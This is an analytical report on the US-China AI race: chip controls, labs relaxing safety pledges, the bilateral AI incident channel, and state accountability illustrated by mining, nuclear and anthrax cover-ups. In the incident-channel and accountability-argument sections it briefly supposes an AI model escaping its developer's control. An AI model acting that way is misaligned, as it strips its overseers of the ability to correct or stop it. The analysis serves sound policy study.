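The administration acted against renting on 16 November, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen, with a rule restricting chip exports to overseas data centres that Chinese companies use to train models. The rule also requires licences for companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Online retailers and social media companies are exempt. The new rule finally repealed Biden's rule. According to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the year-and-a-half delay had let billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips flow to data centres used by Chinese AI companies.

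Rivalry explains why such a rule exists, but not its timing. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was trying hurriedly to look tough after reports that it had ignored chip smuggling. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the Commerce Department. Reuters also observed that Trump often threatens or punishes China over technology shortly before meeting Xi.

Beijing objected at once. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. This is the trade-off in the basic race model, where a policy that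 widens the lead can also increase enmity.

### The June 2026 measures

Until 2026, the US government had mostly left the release of American models to their developers. In June, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in the American national security law publication Lawfare, called the result a licensing system in practice.

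How much China had to do with this is unclear. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreigners, so using them suggests the government was concerned about who abroad could use the models. But a government that simply feared a dangerous model might also have chosen them because they were quick and already available. Outsiders can't easily check the motive, because the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in November, according to The Information, a technology news site.

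Either way, the administration had promised to free AI companies from regulation but took its own country's leading models off the market for almost three weeks. That doesn't fit a simple picture of a state that lets its developers move as fast as they can.

### What the laboratories changed

Three leading American developers have loosened a published commitment and given competition as a reason. They were not all talking about the same competitors.

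Google came closest to naming China when it changed its AI principles in February 2025. It removed pledges, made in 2018, not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote on the company's blog of "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead. The pledges limited what Google would build, not how carefully it would test, so dropping them is not the corner-cutting that the race models describe. Google also had a commercial reason to drop them, because doing so made defence contracts easier to pursue.

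OpenAI's change concerned safety more directly. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards required before releasing a model that could help cause severe harm. In April 2025, the company added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to ensure that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. The clause does not itself weaken any safeguards, but it allows OpenAI to weaken them because a competitor has been less careful.

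In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise it was known for. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company not to train more capable models unless adequate safety measures were in place. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may be less safe. That could be true, but as in Tan's model, every competitor can believe that the others are the less careful ones.

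In its new policy, Anthropic promises to report regularly on risk and to keep its safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'. It also says it will delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This condition is hard to meet because a company in a close race can nearly always doubt that it is ahead.

Competition has also affected the pace of work without changing written policies. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. Its sources blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals. The clearest case of a Chinese company speeding up an American one came in January 2025. After DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the new competitor and wrote that "we will pull up some releases",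 though he didn't say that OpenAI would test them less.

### Chinese conduct that fits a race, and conduct that doesn't

The Chinese state has spent heavily on catching up. It set up a third national chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in May 2024 and an AI investment fund of 60 billion yuan in January 2025. Chinese developers' quick releases are also consistent with a race. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, alleged in a memo that Chinese entities had run "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The accusation comes from a rival government, but one would expect a competitor that is behind and in a hurry to copy.

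China's reluctance to buy American chips is harder to explain as part of a race, since a country short of computing power would be expected to buy every H200 that Washington allowed it. In November, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the chip and said that China was trying to build its own chip industry, in which it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent was defending the administration's chip policy and had an interest in suggesting that China had gained little from it. But his claim that orders were few fits Graylin's report that Chinese companies needed Beijing's approval to buy the H200.

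This looks more like a choice to compete over a longer period than like restraint. Every foreign chip that Chinese companies buy takes revenue from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, so Beijing may accept slower progress now in return for independence later. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were renting restricted Nvidia chips in South-East Asia because they were short of computing power.

Chinese labour rulings may also limit the pursuit of speed by making it harder to dismiss workers whom AI replaces. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published the case of a map-data worker who was dismissed after the employer switched to AI and closed the department. The company argued that AI was a major change in objective circumstances, which Chinese law accepts as grounds for dismissal. The arbitrators disagreed, finding that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and could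 not make the worker bear the consequences. A court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in 2026, after a technology company dismissed an employee who had refused a large pay cut when AI took over the work.

These rulings make it more expensive to replace people with AI, even though the government wants AI in every industry. The authorities evidently care about unemployment, and perhaps about unrest, as well as about adopting AI quickly. But the rulings don't stop companies from using AI, and they don't affect how carefully anyone tests a frontier model.

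### Attempts to limit the rivalry

The two governments have also tried to contain the competition. In May 2024, their officials met in Geneva for their first talks devoted to AI risks. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 was the first by an American president in nearly nine years. The Chinese side saw it as a new start. An article from Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two powers. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists consulted by Stanford's DigiChina project were more cautious, and were unsure how much the new consultation channels would achieve.

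More concrete steps followed in September. US and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States the weekend before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI within the trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of the visit, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported.

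The two sides described the agreement differently. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". Used this way, the term covers AI in general, not only systems that far exceed human abilities. The announcement from Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept the term "artificial intelligence" (*Urgent*, 2026).

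Neither government said what would count as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what information each side would have to share. Before the summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Both a cyberattack by criminals using AI and a model that escapes its developer's control could qualify, but they would call for very different information. A government might hesitate to report an escaped model if the report revealed how advanced its secret systems were.

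Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, described what a working system would need in its article on the plans for November, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It proposed that the two sides first define what counts as a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what would happen to a side that failed to do so. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that there had been too little time to settle these matters in September.

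Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a voice, which Washington is likely to resist. Kratsios said after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The two governments can exchange warnings without settling this disagreement, but common rules with penalties would be much harder to agree on.

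Bessent described modest goals for the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. It was to prevent misunderstandings and let the two sides exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That could still be useful, because countries can share a method of testing for a dangerous ability without revealing how to build a model that has it.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. It also reports that Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm goods and energy as areas for more cooperation, but it doesn't mention any agreement on military decisions.

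That agreement is known from Bessent, who announced it on American television the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", where SI stands for super intelligence. But in the same sentence Bessent narrowed the promise to AI not acting autonomously in "major military actions", and he later spoke only of launching a "major military operation". The broad version would cover a drone that picks its own target, while the narrow one might only require a person to approve the start of a campaign. Bessent did not say in any of these statements how a person must be involved or how either side could check that the other was complying.

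Xi's call for human control is compatible with what Bessent described but much more general. Without a joint text, neither government can easily hold the other to the promise. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the promise, and in the same interview said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. No public account of it is known as of 5 December, though officials could have met without announcing it. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but the summit was a conversation between presidents, and the two sides had promised a meeting of officials. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as due in November. The trade talks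 moved faster. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that a new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### What rivalry caused, and what business competition would have caused anyway

One way to separate the two is to ask which of these decisions would still have made sense if China had no developer near the frontier.

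The US chip controls would not exist without geopolitical rivalry. They cost American companies sales in a huge market, so business competition alone would have worked against them. China's costly effort to replace Nvidia's chips also depends on rivalry, because it is motivated by the fear that Washington could cut off supply. The channel between the two governments for communicating about AI incidents is a product of rivalry too, since each wants to know that an AI failure in the other country is not an attack.

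It is less clear that rivalry caused deregulation. Trump's administration opposed regulation in many industries where China was not a serious competitor, and technology companies would have lobbied against state laws anyway. Rivalry with China gave them a stronger argument, because a rule is harder to defend if it might end the country's lead than if it only costs a company money. It is impossible to say how many rules would exist without that argument, but the Senate's 99 to 1 vote shows that the argument alone doesn't decide the matter.

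Most of the changes at the laboratories would probably have happened without competition from China. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, investors and researchers, and they are closer to one another than to any Chinese developer. OpenAI's clause applies to any frontier developer, and Kaplan spoke only of competitors. Chinese companies face similar pressure at home, where dozens of developers are short of money and a model can lose its users within weeks. That pressure is enough to explain their rapid releases.

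Competition between countries and competition between companies also reinforce each other. A government that wants its companies to beat a foreign rival has less reason to stop them from racing among themselves. Trump declined to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and that decision applied to every American developer, including those whose main worry was another American company.

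## What accountability is, and how it works under authoritarian rule

How seriously a developer takes the risk of an accident depends partly on who could demand an explanation afterwards. Officials in authoritarian states sometimes do have to answer for accidents, although people often assume that nobody there can make them. In China, for example, officials can lose a promotion over deaths in coal mines. Accountability can also fail in a democracy, as it did when the US government hid radioactive releases from its own citizens for decades.

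### An actor, a forum and a consequence

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a person or an institution. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences. The consequences only have to be possible, so a court that acquits a company has still held it to account. The forum also doesn't have to impose the penalty itself. A government auditor usually can't punish a wasteful agency, but parliament can read the audit and put pressure on the minister. Some consequences are informal, such as a ruined reputation.

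Transparency, scrutiny and regulation resemble accountability, but each lacks one of these parts. Suppose an AI company releases a model that helps criminals break into a hospital's computers. If the company published its safety tests, it was transparent, but nobody had to read them and the company did not have to answer anyone who did. If independent researchers examine the model and find the flaw, they have scrutinised the company, but it can ignore them. A law that requires tests before release is regulation, which Bovens treats as a form of control because it directs conduct in advance. The law leads to accountability only if someone can ask the company why it skipped a test and penalise it for a bad answer.

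Accountability requires a company to explain its actions, so it differs from obedience, although the two are easy to confuse in an authoritarian state. A company that withdraws a model because a minister telephoned has obeyed without explaining anything. Even a government with complete power over a company does not hold it accountable for safety if no official ever asks about safety.

Accountability concerns what an actor has already done, but it also affects behavior beforehand, because a manager who expects hard questions has a reason to fix a fault before being asked about it.

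### Who asks the questions

Voters hold officials to account through a chain in which they elect a parliament, parliament questions ministers, and ministers question their civil servants. Private companies are outside this chain, so voters hold them to account mainly through the laws and regulators that politicians create. Legislatures can also summon a company's managers to testify, and courts can often force a company to hand over documents. Courts judge conduct against detailed legal standards, which in Bovens' view makes legal accountability the least ambiguous kind.

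Journalists, campaigners and victims' groups can rarely punish anyone, and Bovens leaves open whether answering to them amounts to full accountability. A newspaper report hurts a company mainly because voters, customers or prosecutors can act on it. A state that weakens its courts and elections therefore makes its journalists less effective, even if it lets them publish.

Upward accountability, or accountability to a superior, is much older than the democratic kinds. In 1085, William I of England required landowners to declare what they held, and royal agents recorded the answers in the Domesday Books. Every large organisation still relies on similar reporting to superiors. In a democracy, the minister at the top must in turn answer to parliament and the voters. No outside body can question the leaders of a one-party state, though rivals inside the party may remove them.

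Upward accountability can be fast and harsh, because a superior can dismiss an official without a trial. But the superior learns about failures mostly from the people who would be punished for them, and may care more about output than safety. Courts and journalists have other sources, including the people who were hurt.

### Why rulers need bad news and often don't get it

Rulers who face no free elections still want to know which officials are corrupt or incompetent, because such officials waste money and provoke unrest. These officials have strong reasons to hide their failings. A free press would expose them, but it would also show discontented people how many others share their anger.

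*China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen, 2014) uses a formal model to show how a regime can get some of the benefit without the danger. The regime lets journalists investigate lower-level officials, which gives those officials a reason to behave, and adjusts how much reporting it allows according to the level of social tension.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that censors let the press report serious grievances in at most 10% of towns. If 6% of towns have such a grievance, the press reports all of them and exposes every official responsible. If 30% do, readers still see only 10% and can't tell how widespread the trouble is, so an uprising looks riskier to join. But two-thirds of the failing officials also escape exposure. A ruler who depends on the same press is misinformed too, most badly when conditions are worst. Chinese leaders partly avoid this problem by having state journalists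 write confidential reports that only officials may read.

If this reasoning is right, censors should tolerate much criticism and concentrate on removing posts that help people act together. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) tested that prediction in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors had time to read them, and later checked which ones had disappeared. They analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts from the roughly 3.7 million collected on 85 topics. Censors had removed roughly 13% of posts overall.

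King and colleagues then found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. They compared the share of posts that censors deleted during a burst with the share deleted on the same topic at other times. For events that might lead to collective action, such as protests, the share was 27 percentage points higher during the burst, on average. For news about government policy it was 1 point lower, and for other news 4 points lower. During the collective action events, censors deleted posts that supported the government as well as posts that attacked it. Harsh criticism of the country's leaders did not make deletion more likely, although criticism of the censors did.

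Some of the deleted discussions had little to do with politics. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour spread through Zhejiang province that the iodine in salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy salt. Censors deleted many of the posts, apparently because large numbers of people were acting together without official direction. They also deleted many angry posts about children poisoned by lead from battery factories. People wrote that hospitals had refused to release the results of lead tests, and villagers had gathered at a factory to demand answers.

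The lead case shows why this kind of censorship matters for safety. Victims of an accident have a strong reason to find one another, because together they can compare evidence, hire a lawyer or confront the company. Censors who tolerate individual complaints may still step in when victims join forces and could hold someone to account.

The study could not count posts that people were afraid to write or that automatic filters blocked, and it did not measure the effect of arrests. It also covered social media, where the rules may differ from those for professional journalists. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, examined 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and argued that the Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, contrasts that view with King and colleagues' finding. Both could be right if censors hold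 newspapers to a stricter standard than bloggers. Tai also found that, over time, the authorities banned fewer reports and instead told the media how to cover more of them.

Private companies do much of the deleting, and the state can fine them or shut them down if they delete too little. This gives them a reason to remove more than the state needs. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends this point to AI developers, using experiments that test which requests Chinese models refuse.

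China has become less tolerant since 2011. Economic journalism used to have more freedom, but *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes a clampdown on it that included arrests of people who reported bad economic news. It also describes how state-owned and large private companies suppress damaging stories, either by pressing the state to censor them or by paying the media to drop them. So a powerful company may escape scrutiny even when the leadership doesn't want to protect it.

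### Death targets in Chinese coal mines

Chinese coal mining shows upward accountability with real penalties. From 2004, Beijing gave each province annual ceilings for accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded them risked their promotions. This met every part of Bovens' definition, because officials had to report accidents, their superiors judged the results, and careers depended on the judgement.

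Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang studied these ceilings in a 2017 paper. They found far more reported death totals just below a ceiling than just above it. Safer work alone would not explain that pattern, which suggests that some officials adjusted their figures. But reported deaths also declined more in provinces that gave city officials similar incentives, so the targets may have made work safer as well.

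*Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022) collects 180 failed cover-ups of Chinese coal mining accidents, in which 1,053 people died. In 85% of them, those responsible tried to hide the whole accident. In the rest, they admitted the accident but understated the number of deaths. Chinese rules place accidents in a higher class at 3, 10 and 30 deaths, and a higher class brings investigators from a higher level of government. In 93% of the cases where deaths were understated, the false figure moved the accident down exactly one class. When an explosion at the state-owned Babao mine killed 36 people in 2013, the original report gave 29 deaths.

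Mine owners needed help to keep such secrets. Local authorities took part in 17% of the cover-ups, including four of the five accidents that killed at least 30 people. In Hunan province, an owner offered the families of three dead miners 1.3 million yuan for each man, with the last payments due only if the deaths stayed secret for five months. The families agreed to say the men had died of a stomach disease. After a blast at the Lijiawa mine killed 34 miners and a rescuer in 2008, mine officials hid the disaster from the public for 85 days by moving bodies and paying journalists 2.6 million yuan.

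Only 27% of the accidents came to light within two days, when rescuers had the best chance of saving anyone. About 5% stayed hidden for more than a year, and one that killed 24 miners stayed hidden for more than three years.

Those deceived included senior officials of the ruling party, who had set the targets to reduce deaths. Their inspectors were poorly placed to find the truth because local safety offices depended on local governments for money. Jia and Nie (2017), in *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths*, found that death rates tended to rise when control of the industry moved to lower levels of government, and attributed this to collusion between regulators and mining firms.

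Even so, mining almost certainly became much safer. Official deaths per million tons of coal fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. If the earlier figure was complete and the true rate never fell, mines would have had to hide 47 of every 48 deaths in 2019. The official total of 225 deaths in 2020 also roughly matched a Hong Kong labour rights group's count, according to China Labour Bulletin's *China trumpets new coal mine safety achievements in 2020* (2021). But the group relied heavily on published reports, so it would have missed a well-hidden accident. Yang and colleagues could study only cover-ups that someone exposed, so nobody knows how many succeeded.

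Pressure from above can improve safety and also distort the evidence about it. Coal mining deaths are hard to hide forever because they leave bodies and grieving families. Superiors depend even more on what subordinates choose to report when they want to learn about near misses or flaws that haven't yet hurt anyone.

### Three secrets at Chernobyl

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet institutions had hidden the reactor's defects from its operators, which could have helped cause the accident. Afterwards, they hid the explosion from the public and part of its cause from the rest of the world.

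The reactor, an RBMK, had a dangerous design. Its power could surge if large steam bubbles formed in the core, as the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes* explained in August 1986. Operators normally kept some control rods in the core to absorb neutrons and hold the power down. If too few were in place, an emergency shutdown could also raise the power at first instead of lowering it.

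Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer who supervised the fatal test and later went to prison, wrote in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International that the manuals required operators to shut the reactor down if the reserve fell below the equivalent of 15 rods. This rule was added after an accident at a Leningrad plant in 1975. The manuals contained no warning that the shutdown system itself became dangerous at low reserves, and staff thought the rule was meant to keep power evenly spread through the core. The operators broke the rule on the night of the accident without knowing about this danger.

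Dyatlov had an obvious interest in blaming the designers. So does the plant, which says in its own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident* (Chernobyl NPP), that the designers knew of the reactor's shortcomings and did not tell the staff. But the state's investigators also found the design at fault. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) includes translated Politburo records in which Boris Shcherbina, the head of the investigation, told the Soviet leadership on 3 July 1986 that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". Stations that used them had suffered 381 emergency shutdowns in five years. Shcherbina wanted to stop building the reactors.

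The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes a KGB report that warned the party's Central Committee about shortcomings in the plant's construction as early as February 1979. Reporting by the secret police could not replace a forum outside the party, because nobody could make the leaders explain what they had done about the warning.

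The explosion itself stayed secret for about two days. Swedish scientists detected the fallout and worked out where it came from. The CIA learned of the accident from Sweden on 28 April, shortly before the official Soviet announcement. The delay left Soviet citizens without the information they needed to stay indoors and avoid contaminated food.

Moscow was more open about the cause, but only partly. On 8 July, the KGB listed the facts about Chernobyl to be classified, in a document the Wilson Center has published. Yet seven weeks later, a Soviet delegation told an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) meeting in Vienna about major design deficiencies as well as human error, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why the Chernobyl reactor failed* reported. The delegation argued that only flagrant violations of the rules could have turned those deficiencies into a disaster, and Nuclear Engineering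 International notes that this argument became the basis of the agency's first report. The IAEA's revised report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), drew on information that emerged later and appeared after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

The punishments matched the official account of the cause. Shcherbina's commission had also blamed the ministry and the institutes behind the reactor, but it was the plant's managers and engineers who went to prison. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a failure, outsiders struggle to establish who is responsible, and those with power can pass the blame down. At the Politburo meeting, Mikhail Gorbachev attacked the nuclear industry for building plants close to cities, though Savranskaya points out that the party leadership had approved those decisions itself.

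Chernobyl is good evidence that weak accountability can make a technology more dangerous. No independent regulator or court could force the reactor's designers to warn its operators. But authoritarian rule was not the only source of the secrecy. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design, also built the country's nuclear weapons and brought military habits of secrecy to civilian power.

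### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

Military secrecy was even stricter in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory there and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but two pathologists hid notes and tissue samples that later helped show that the victims had inhaled the spores.

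The government kept the cause from residents, from the doctors treating them and from foreign states for 13 years. In 1992, Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief of the Sverdlovsk region at the time of the leak, said that the military was responsible. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in the journal *Science* that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

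Local health workers vaccinated tens of thousands of people, so the authorities were not indifferent to the outbreak. They were hiding a weapons programme that broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed. Any government with an illegal programme would have a reason to lie about such an accident, but the Soviet government could sustain the lie for longer because newspapers couldn't investigate it and victims' relatives couldn't sue.

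### Secret programmes in democracies

The United States acted similarly when it made nuclear weapons. In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine in an experiment called the Green Run. Nobody warned the people downwind, who could take in the iodine through milk and vegetables. They learned of it in 1986, when the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages of documents after pressure from journalists and local campaigners.

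Britain did something similar after a 1957 fire in a plutonium reactor at Windscale. The public knew about the fire, and the government destroyed milk from nearby farms. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the inquiry's full report, which stayed secret until 1988.

The table compares these cases with two others. In 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, the Soviet counterpart of Hanford. In 1979, a commercial reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

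| Case | Type of state | Military secrecy | What the public didn't know | Time until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green Run, 1949 | Democracy | Yes | The release of iodine | 36 years |
| Mayak, 1957 | One-party state | Yes | The explosion | About 32 years |
| Windscale, 1957 | Democracy | Yes | The full inquiry report | 30 years |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | One-party state | Yes | The source of the anthrax | 13 years |
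| Chernobyl, 1986 | One-party state | Partly | The explosion | 2 days |
| Exposed Chinese mine cover-ups | One-party state | No | Accidents or the number of deaths | Within a year in 95% of cases |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Democracy | No | The accident | Hours |

Both democratic and authoritarian states kept military programmes secret for more than a decade. The difference between political systems is easier to see in civilian industry, where a coal mine in China could hide dozens of deaths for months, while the accident at Three Mile Island was on the news the same day. Secrecy and authoritarian rule often occur together, but each can weaken accountability without the other.

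Seven cases can't show how large either effect is, and they may understate the effect of authoritarian rule. Historians can read the Politburo's discussions of Chernobyl because the Soviet state collapsed. China's ruling party still controls its archives, so its best-kept secrets would not appear in a list like this one.

Political systems also differ in what happens once a secret starts to leak. In 1984, a federal court in Tennessee ruled that environmental laws applied to the nuclear weapons plant at Oak Ridge, which the government had treated as largely exempt. In 1989, the FBI raided the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, and in 1992 its former operator, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. No individual was charged, and the penalties came decades after much of the contamination. Still, the government had investigated and prosecuted one of its own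 weapons contractors. In the Soviet Union, the physicist Andrei Sakharov was still complaining to Gorbachev in 1988 that officials were blocking publication of a nuclear engineer's account of Chernobyl.

Mayak contaminated its neighbours much more severely than Hanford did, partly because it poured highly radioactive waste into a river that villagers drank from. The lack of any public check on the plant probably contributed. But the Soviet Union was also poorer and rushing to catch up with the American bomb, so it had the same motive to cut corners as the runner-up in the race models.

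Arms-race rivalry was also part of the reason the democracies hid these dangers from their own voters. The Green Run appears to have been a test of methods for detecting Soviet plutonium production from the air. Macmillan suppressed the Windscale report because Britain was seeking closer nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that evidence of carelessness would put the Americans off.

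## The argument that a less accountable state must not lead

The usual case for keeping authoritarian states behind in AI is an argument about accountability. It has four premises:

1. An authoritarian state can build frontier models, and would do so.
2. Its developers would face fewer independent examiners than developers in a democracy.
3. Less examination makes dangerous models, or dangerous uses of models, more likely.
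4. A lead for accountable states reduces that danger by more than the haste needed to keep the lead adds to it.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because a dangerous rival justifies hurrying only if hurrying makes the world safer.

One version of the argument is about accidents, where a developer releases a model that escapes control or helps criminals because nobody could make the developer fix it first. The other is about repression, where the model works as intended and a government uses it to watch and coerce people. Better engineering reduces the risk of accidents, but a model that follows instructions more reliably makes repression easier.

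People often add that a pause only hands a rival the lead. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a framework for pacing the development of frontier models in September 2026, an opinion article on the British site UnHerd made this objection in its title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). The objection depends on what a rival does while others wait, not on how accountable the rival is, so it would apply equally to two democracies or two companies. In the formal race models, it holds only if the rival would go ahead regardless of the pause.

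### Anthropic's case for a 12 to 24 month lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, makes the argument most fully. It describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and armies.

In the good scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China doesn't match American companies' 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set rules for the technology and fix weaknesses in their computer systems. In the bad scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use in its economy and armed forces faster than the United States does, and sells cheap models and data centres across the developing world.

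The good scenario would require a lead about three times as long as the four to eight months found by the most reliable tests in mid-2026. Anthropic wants the US government to stop chip smuggling, close off access to rented computing power abroad, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, punish unauthorised distillation and promote exports of American AI. Most of these measures would slow down China rather than speed up American developers, which matters for premise 4.

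Anthropic gives most weight to repression and military power. It argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people willing to carry out surveillance and coercion, and that powerful AI could end this dependence. Its main example is Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. Like Chan, it warns about what China could have done to American infrastructure if it had built a model like Mythos first.

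One version of the argument concerns accidents. Anthropic expects that in a "neck-and-neck" race, with Chinese models level or close behind, companies in both countries will release models without prudent testing and governments will avoid regulating them. It treats this as a reason to widen the US lead. The basic race model supports the same conclusion, provided that the attempt doesn't make the rival much more hostile. But an attempt that fails, or that provokes China into a larger effort, could produce the close race that Anthropic fears.

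Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and thinks the talks would go best if the United States had a large advantage. By June the company was urging its rivals towards a form of AI arms control, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026).

Chinese state media treated all this as one campaign. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) called the May paper ill-timed because it came out during Trump's visit to Beijing, and complained that Anthropic had recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue. The paper in fact recommends both. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay, but the state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's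 calls to slow AI* (2026). A company that has just asked its government to hold back a rival country will have difficulty persuading that rival to accept a slowdown.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. They would leave Chinese companies, which sell competing models at much lower prices, with fewer chips and no access to the outputs of Anthropic's models. Nvidia has the opposite interest because it wants to sell chips to China, and it calls the controls misguided. These interests do not show that either company is wrong, but they are reasons to check both companies' claims against other evidence. Anthropic's estimate that the present lead is "at least several months" agrees with the independent tests.

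### Whether an authoritarian state can build frontier models

Many economists have thought that autocracies are poorly suited to innovation. A ruler can seize a successful company, which discourages people from building one, and new wealth can create rivals to the ruler. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used Chinese data on facial recognition to test whether AI is an exception. They combined records of local unrest, purchases by police and other public security agencies, and the software that AI companies registered with the government.

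Beraja and colleagues found that unrest led local security agencies to buy more facial recognition, mostly in the following quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, the researchers used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely. Weather that normally encourages unrest had less effect in places whose security agencies had already bought more AI. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing.

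The purchases also helped the companies. Two years after its first contract from a security agency in an area with above-average recent unrest, a company was producing about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. Some of these were for commercial customers. Companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, because the state pays for technology that helps it stay in power and the companies use what they learn to build more.

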